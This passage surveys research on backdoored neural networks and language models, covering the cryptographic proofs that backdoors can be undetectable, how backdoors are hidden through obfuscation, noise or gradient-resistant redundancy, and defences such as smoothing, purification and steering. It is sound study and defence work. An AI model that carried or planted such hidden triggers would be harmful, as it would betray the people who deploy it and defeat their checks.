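In the paper's introduction, Goldwasser and colleagues make the much broader claim that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". The signature theorem supports this for any classifier, provided the buyer can only query the model. If the buyer has the weights, the theorems cover only networks with a single hidden layer of random features that training never changes. Modern networks have many layers, and training normally adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves call the white-box result a proof of concept, and they leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

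The theorems rule out an efficient detector that is guaranteed to work on every classifier. A detector could still catch 95% of the trojans made in some other way, such as the data poisoning used for nearly all of TrojAI's. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that poisoning probably does not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical defences pick up traces of it. The theorems therefore give little help to an attacker who can only add a few pictures to someone else's training set, though a supplier who controls the whole training process, like Snoogle, is better placed to use them.

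Later work suggests that the restriction to one layer was mostly a limit of the first proofs rather than a real limit on attackers. Other researchers have proved results for deeper networks, though each proof has its own restriction.

### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers networks of any depth, trained by any method, provided the supplier obfuscates the finished network before delivery. Obfuscation rewrites the network so that it computes the same function but nobody can make sense of its inner workings. An honest supplier might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

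The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of obfuscation which guarantees that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Suppose the clean network is given a lock that opens only if a pseudorandom generator, applied to part of the input, outputs a stored number. The generator expands a short seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a random one. If the stored number is truly random, almost certainly no input opens the lock, so the network behaves exactly as it did before, and obfuscation hides the addition. If the stored number is instead the generator's output on a secret seed, that seed opens the lock, but nobody else can efficiently tell that anything has changed.

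With a signature check added, the backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, a combination that the 2022 paper left open. The assumptions are that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, and cryptographers have built candidates for both. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the undetectability result, but not non-replicability, to language models. For this they also assume that a message can be hidden in a normal-looking prompt, for instance in a pattern of typing errors.

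The work is purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as far from practical. A more basic limitation is that the clean models in the comparison must also be obfuscated, so the theorem matters only in a market where honest suppliers obfuscate their models. If most suppliers deliver ordinary networks, an obfuscated one will stand out, and the bank can refuse it without knowing whether it contains a backdoor.

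### Deep networks without obfuscation

Two papers from 2026 prove white-box results for deep networks without needing obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that their backdoor is statistically undetectable, which is the stronger kind of undetectability. Even a test with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than chance at detecting it.

The theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a much smaller set of m numbers. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, without merging different signals or exaggerating small differences. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

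This backdoor lets the key holder make a large change to any input while leaving the network's output almost unchanged, rather than flipping its label. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find any pair of very different inputs whose outputs are this close. Bogdanov and colleagues say that such pairs could cause false or missed matches in sensitive systems, but they also suggest a benign use, proving who trained a model. The theorem doesn't cover most ordinary classifiers, because a final layer that reduces everything to, say, ten classes doesn't preserve distances.

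The guarantee also depends on heavy compression. If a network compresses n inputs to m numbers, the best possible test has an advantage of roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, and a simple test based on the sum of the squared weights comes close to that. Bogdanov and colleagues tried the method on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, with a network that compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier on top of the network's output was about 89% accurate, so a network can meet the conditions and still be useful. But √(256/784) is 0.57, too large for the theorem to promise much about a network of that size. They leave the exact figure for future work.

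Bogdanov and colleagues also tested how hard the backdoor is to imitate, using single random layers with 100 inputs. The planted changes moved the output 200 to 400 million times less than the best changes three search algorithms could find. The theorem doesn't cover a backdoor that strong, because a test with unlimited computing power could detect it. They think it plausible that every such test would be too slow to run, but they haven't proved it.

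*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers the models most similar to those TrojAI tested. Its method adds a backdoor to already trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, so that they assign any picture with the trigger to a class the attacker chose. The paper proves that, if sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient test with access to the weights can reliably distinguish the backdoored model from a clean reference model.

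A clean reference is difficult to define for an already trained network, because the network has one fixed set of weights and there is no natural distribution of clean models to compare it with. Choudhary and colleagues create one by adding random noise to the original weights. They show that the noisy copies give the same answers as the original, under a condition on how confidently the original classifies. They argue that a fair detector has to accept these copies because they are harmless, and therefore has to accept the backdoored model too.

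The argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out a detector that flags every noisy model, and a buyer may not mind rejecting clean models with added noise. If honest suppliers don't add noise to their weights, such a detector will catch this backdoor and raise few false alarms in practice. An attacker could respond by making the noise look routine, for example by presenting it as a privacy measure. The buyer would then have to distinguish backdoored models from clean noisy ones, which is the case the theorem covers.

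In experiments with three network designs and three image datasets, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 93.5% to 99.6%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The larger losses are a problem for the theory. If the noisy copies give the same answers as the original, they lose no accuracy, and a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could identify the backdoored model by testing it on labelled pictures. If the noise reduces accuracy, the copies aren't equivalent to the original. Neither possibility contradicts an asymptotic theorem, but both leave doubt about whether its guarantee applies to networks of this size.

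Choudhary and colleagues also ran three existing detectors on the backdoored models: Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN. Their average advantage in telling backdoored models from clean ones was 0.12, where 0 is guessing. But all three work by searching for a trigger. Testing weight-based detectors, like those that caught NJUST's trojans, would have given better evidence of whether the proof holds in practice.

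## Defences that do not depend on finding the backdoor

The bank that bought Snoogle's loan classifier may never learn whether it contains a backdoor. Backdoors have been proved undetectable only in some kinds of network, but ordinary trojans can be hard to find too. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a language-model benchmark presented at ICML 2026, found that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three defences that don't require the bank to find a backdoor: checking how Snoogle trained the model, training it further, and adding noise to its inputs.

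### Verifying the training

Cryptographic methods let a company prove that it ran a long computation correctly, and the customer can check the proof much faster than repeating the work. The bank could demand a proof that Snoogle ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. Because Snoogle can hide a backdoor in the random numbers alone, the bank has to control those too. It could supply them itself, require Snoogle to prove that it sampled them properly, or have several servers generate them together by a coin-flipping protocol. In such a protocol, each server commits to a secret random string before it sees the others, and then the servers combine all the strings. One honest server is enough, because combining a truly random string with the others gives a random result.

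Proving all this takes considerably more computation than the training itself. A bigger problem is that the scheme suits a customer who knows exactly which program to run and only needs the hardware. Many customers are paying for expertise, and if Snoogle also designs the training program, a proof that it followed its own design offers little protection. Verification wouldn't stop data poisoning either, since honest training on doctored images of stop signs still produces the trojan. TrojAI's defender can't use this approach, because they receive only the finished model.

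### Training the model further

The bank could instead train the delivered network a little more on its own data, hoping to disrupt any backdoor in far fewer steps than full training needs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. An attacker can convert any network into one that gives the same output on every input but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever loss function the bank uses. The new network has one more layer and is at most a constant factor larger.

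Gradient descent computes how a tiny change to each weight alone would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights accordingly. The converted network stores its weights redundantly, so changing any single one has no effect. A simplified example is a network that computes a quantity three times and uses the median. If all three copies are 2.0 and one changes to 2.1, the median is still 2.0. Every entry of the gradient is therefore zero, and the weights do not change.

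A bank that tried to remove a backdoor with gradient descent would soon notice that training had no effect, which is itself suspicious. It could then change many weights at once, or train a fresh network to imitate the delivered one on ordinary loan applications. The new network wouldn't learn a hidden signature check, because ordinary applications don't contain valid signatures. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on a few steps of gradient descent, but it doesn't rule out more drastic retraining.

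Trojans often survive further training even when nobody has protected them in this way. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that saves compute by training a small add-on to a language model instead of all its weights. They found it notably ineffective at removing backdoors, partly because its changes are weak compared with the original weights.

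Stronger retraining can damage the model. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), fine-tuning on clean data left attack success above 83% for five of six attacks on one model. On another model, it cut one attack's success to 0.20% but also lowered the score on ordinary inputs from 83.56 to 8.66. The paper's method, OrthoPurify, removes only the directions in the weights that the attack has taken over, and it brought attack success to 0% in every setting tested.

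### Averaging over noisy inputs

The third option is to leave the model as it is and change how the bank uses it. The bank makes several copies of each application, adds random noise to each copy, and averages the classifier's answers. Researchers had already used this technique, called randomized smoothing, against adversarial examples.

Suppose that the classifier's score depends only on the loan amount and runs from −1 (refuse) to +1 (approve), and that the bank averages the score over all amounts within $400 of the one requested. A customer of Snoogle's changes the amount by $40. The two averaging windows are each $800 wide and overlap by $760, so the averages can differ only because of the $40 in each window that the other doesn't cover. Even if the backdoor moves the original score from −1 to +1, the averaged score can change by at most (40 + 40)/800, or 0.1.

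If the bank used noise of only $20, the windows would be $40 wide and would not overlap, so the score could still go from −1 to +1. In this example, a change of size n can move the average by at most n/σ, where σ is the size of the noise, so σ has to be much larger than n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for inputs with many dimensions. It holds however maliciously Snoogle designed the classifier, and the defence needs only a constant number of queries.

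The noise also blurs distinctions that the bank needs. If the right policy is to approve loans up to $10,000 and refuse larger ones, the averaged classifier will not clearly approve or refuse loans between $9,600 and $10,400. The proof that accuracy stays close to the original therefore assumes that the right answer changes smoothly with the input, though the bank can also measure accuracy directly on its own data.

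An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change to the input. Goldwasser and colleagues say their signature backdoor, with an error-correcting code added, would survive noise much smaller than the change that activates it. In the worst case, enough noise to disable the backdoor would make the classifier useless on honest applications. The bank would then need some other way to spot large changes.

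Averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input also fails against an attacker who has chosen the beneficiaries in advance. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office that buys a fraud detector from a company called Eve, which has a secret list of favoured people. Eve can make the model wrong on a favoured person's tax filing and on everything close to it. The model then gives the wrong answer on all the noisy copies of that filing, and the affected region is too small to reduce the model's overall accuracy noticeably.

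### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2024 paper proposes querying the model on inputs far from the filing in question. It compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The method draws on an idea from 1980s computer science, that a program that is usually right can be corrected by running it on random inputs and working out the answer that matters from the results.

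Suppose the number to be predicted is close to a linear function of n inputs, and the model is very accurate except on a few inputs that Eve chose. To get an answer for a filing, the tax office picks two random points on a straight line through it, runs the model on both, and extends the line through the two answers back to the filing. If the answers are 5.9 at a distance of 9 from the filing and 6.0 at a distance of 10, the answer for the filing is 5.0. Each point on its own is equally likely to fall anywhere among the possible inputs, so it will probably miss Eve's bad ones. The office repeats this several times and takes the median, so a few unlucky draws don't spoil the result.

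The points on the line should mostly be far from the filing and close together. Evenly spread points would fall near the centre far too often, because only one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of a 100-dimensional ball's volume lies within half the radius of the centre. But extending a line that far from points so close together magnifies errors. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the first answer changes the result by 0.1. The theorem requires the model to be 20n times as accurate on most inputs as the final answer needs to be, a factor of 2,000 for 100 input variables. A refined version reduces the magnification somewhat if the noise in the true labels isn't malicious.

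In return, the number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the office needs no labelled data. Training a new linear model would require at least proportionally more examples as n grows. The method extends to polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on each line. The magnification is then about (nd²)ᵈ, ignoring constants, which is 160,000 for a quadratic function of 100 inputs.

These local methods clean one answer at a time. The paper also has a global method that produces a whole clean model. It applies when each input is a list of yes/no values and the true function is close to a sum of a few parities (whether an even or odd number of certain values are "yes"), each with a substantial weight. These functions include shallow decision trees. A known algorithm finds the important parities by querying the suspect model. The office then estimates their weights from fresh labelled data, so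 the new model doesn't depend on anything Eve chose.

Goldwasser and colleagues count a defence as successful if its cleaned answers are essentially the same as those from a clean source the defender would trust, such as a model the defender had trained. This must hold whatever model Eve supplied. With the basic linear method, the cleaned answers are within a small margin of the trusted source's, and Eve can still choose where in that margin an answer falls.

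The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the office can check with a labelled sample. It also requires the true relationship to belong to the right family of functions. This is the only assumption security depends on, and it is easier to accept than trusting Eve, because Eve doesn't control how income relates to fraud.

But it is also a strong assumption. The main theorems require inputs distributed uniformly over a known set, and nobody has shown that photographs or conversations fit any of these families. Training a linear model also takes so little compute that the tax office could do it itself. The advantage of cleaning over retraining is clearer for functions equivalent to decision trees of depth log n, where cleaning takes polynomial time and the known method of learning from scratch takes about n^(log n). The paper calls its results preliminary evidence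 that such techniques could work on real models.

### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

A defender can also check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this approach for a defender with full access to the model. This is easier than inspecting the model in advance, because during an attack the defender has an input that contains the trigger.

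The theory models backdoor defence as a game between an attacker and a guard. The attacker picks a function that answers 0 or 1, and then a trigger is drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker then produces a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The guard receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which. The trigger has to be random because, if the attacker chose it, adding a backdoor to one function could look just like removing a backdoor from another, and the guard could only guess. The theory therefore does not cover Eve's list of favoured people, although the 2024 work on removal does.

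With unlimited computing power, the guard's success depends on ε and on the VC dimension (Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension) of the functions the attacker may use. The VC dimension measures how flexible these functions are, as the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every possible combination of answers. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. The guard labels about 200,000 random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and compares the two functions on the incoming input. At least four times in five, the sample contains none of the altered inputs, so the new function doesn't reproduce the backdoor. Repeating this many times and taking a majority vote reduces the guard's error rate to about 0.15%. If the VC dimension were around a million, no guard could be reliable against the same backdoor.

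A cryptographic backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a million, so the main obstacle to defending against it is computing time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient guard exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient guard for general polynomial-size circuits can recognise a triggered input noticeably better than by guessing.

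Decision trees have a much faster defence when inputs are uniformly random yes/no values. The guard counts the questions on the path to the tree's answer and rejects the input if there are too many. An answer reached after 30 questions applies to only one input in a billion, and a narrow backdoor needs an answer that rare. In a clean tree with 1,000 possible answers, fewer than one ordinary input in a million requires that many questions. The check takes no longer than running the tree once, but it depends on a structure that neural networks don't have.

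### TrojAI's mitigation rounds

TrojAI's researchers took a more experimental approach when the program added mitigation in its second phase. Their methods rejected or cleaned suspicious inputs, or corrected the model itself. SEAM (selective amnesia), for example, corrects a model by first retraining it on randomly labelled clean data, which makes it forget both its normal task and the trojan. It then retrains the model on the normal task with a small set of correctly labelled data.

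The program scored these methods with a measure called Fidelity:

Fidelity = (fall in attack success rate ÷ original attack success rate) × (accuracy afterwards ÷ accuracy before)

If a method cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its Fidelity is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.85. For a clean model, the first factor is set at 1, so Fidelity falls if the method lowers the model's accuracy. For language models, the program replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

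The best results Reese and colleagues report for the June 2024 image round came from PSMA (Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis), developed by SRI International. PSMA is a separate network that compares the suspect classifier's internal activity on an incoming picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures. It then either rejects the picture or corrects the activity so that the classifier gives the right answer.

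| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy, trojaned models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Elsewhere, the same chapter gives the last Fidelity score as 0.94. Pruning stopped almost as many attacks as rejection, but it ruined many clean models. Even the best method left 7% of attacks working. PSMA had also learned from 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned, and from examples of triggered pictures, which a real attacker wouldn't provide. In another test, attack success after correction rose from 18% to 29% when the reference pictures came from a different domain.

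A language-model round followed in October 2024. SRI's method for language models, Tele-LoRA, predicts a small correction to the weights from the model's activity on harmless sentences. The Tele-LoRA experiments that Reese and colleagues describe mostly concern jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, so the results are weak evidence about trojans.

Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a trojan completely without harming the model is "an unsolved scientific problem". A defender can't calculate Fidelity for a model bought from a stranger, because Fidelity depends on attack success, which can't be measured without the trigger.

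### Disabling backdoors in language models

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from November, describes three new methods for disabling a backdoor before anyone triggers it. One finds and removes the directions in a LoRA add-on that carry the backdoor's influence, which cut attack success from nearly 100% to under 10%. Another works during training, steering any malicious behaviour into a separate block that the developer can later switch off. It cut attack success to between 0 and 10% in most tests, but a buyer of a finished model can't use it.

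*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) describes the third method, which suits such a buyer better because it needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. The defender makes several copies of the suspect model and plants a different, known backdoor in each. Each copy is paired with a second version trained on the same clean data without the backdoor. Subtracting one from the other shows what the planted backdoor changed. Parts that change repeatedly across these pairs probably help to link triggers with behaviour in general, so the defender suppresses or resets them in the suspect model, then trains it briefly to restore its fluency.

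Li and Kim also found why backdoors are so hard to remove. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the link between trigger and behaviour was stored in the MLP layers, which process each word position separately, and many of these layers held copies of it. The backdoor still worked after the researchers undid the malicious changes in up to 11 consecutive layers, and even after they shuffled the changes between layers. Their method removed several kinds of backdoor, including ones that inserted malicious code. However, it assumes that the attacker's backdoor uses the same parts of the model as the defender's practice backdoors, and an attacker who knew the method could try to avoid those parts.

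A defence may lower the attack success rate only temporarily. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) examines defences that remove directions from LoRA adapters and finds that a suppressed backdoor can return after brief retraining.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations as it runs. They had in mind people who download "abliterated" models, whose weights have been altered by the uploader so that the models stop refusing requests. Comparing such a model with the original does little to reveal a backdoor, because abliteration also changes the weights.

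Steering along a general direction, built from six questions Anthropic had used to detect hidden behaviour, worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. TrojAI's Fidelity measure for language models relies on a multiple-choice test, so a treatment could score well on it despite making the model noticeably worse at writing.
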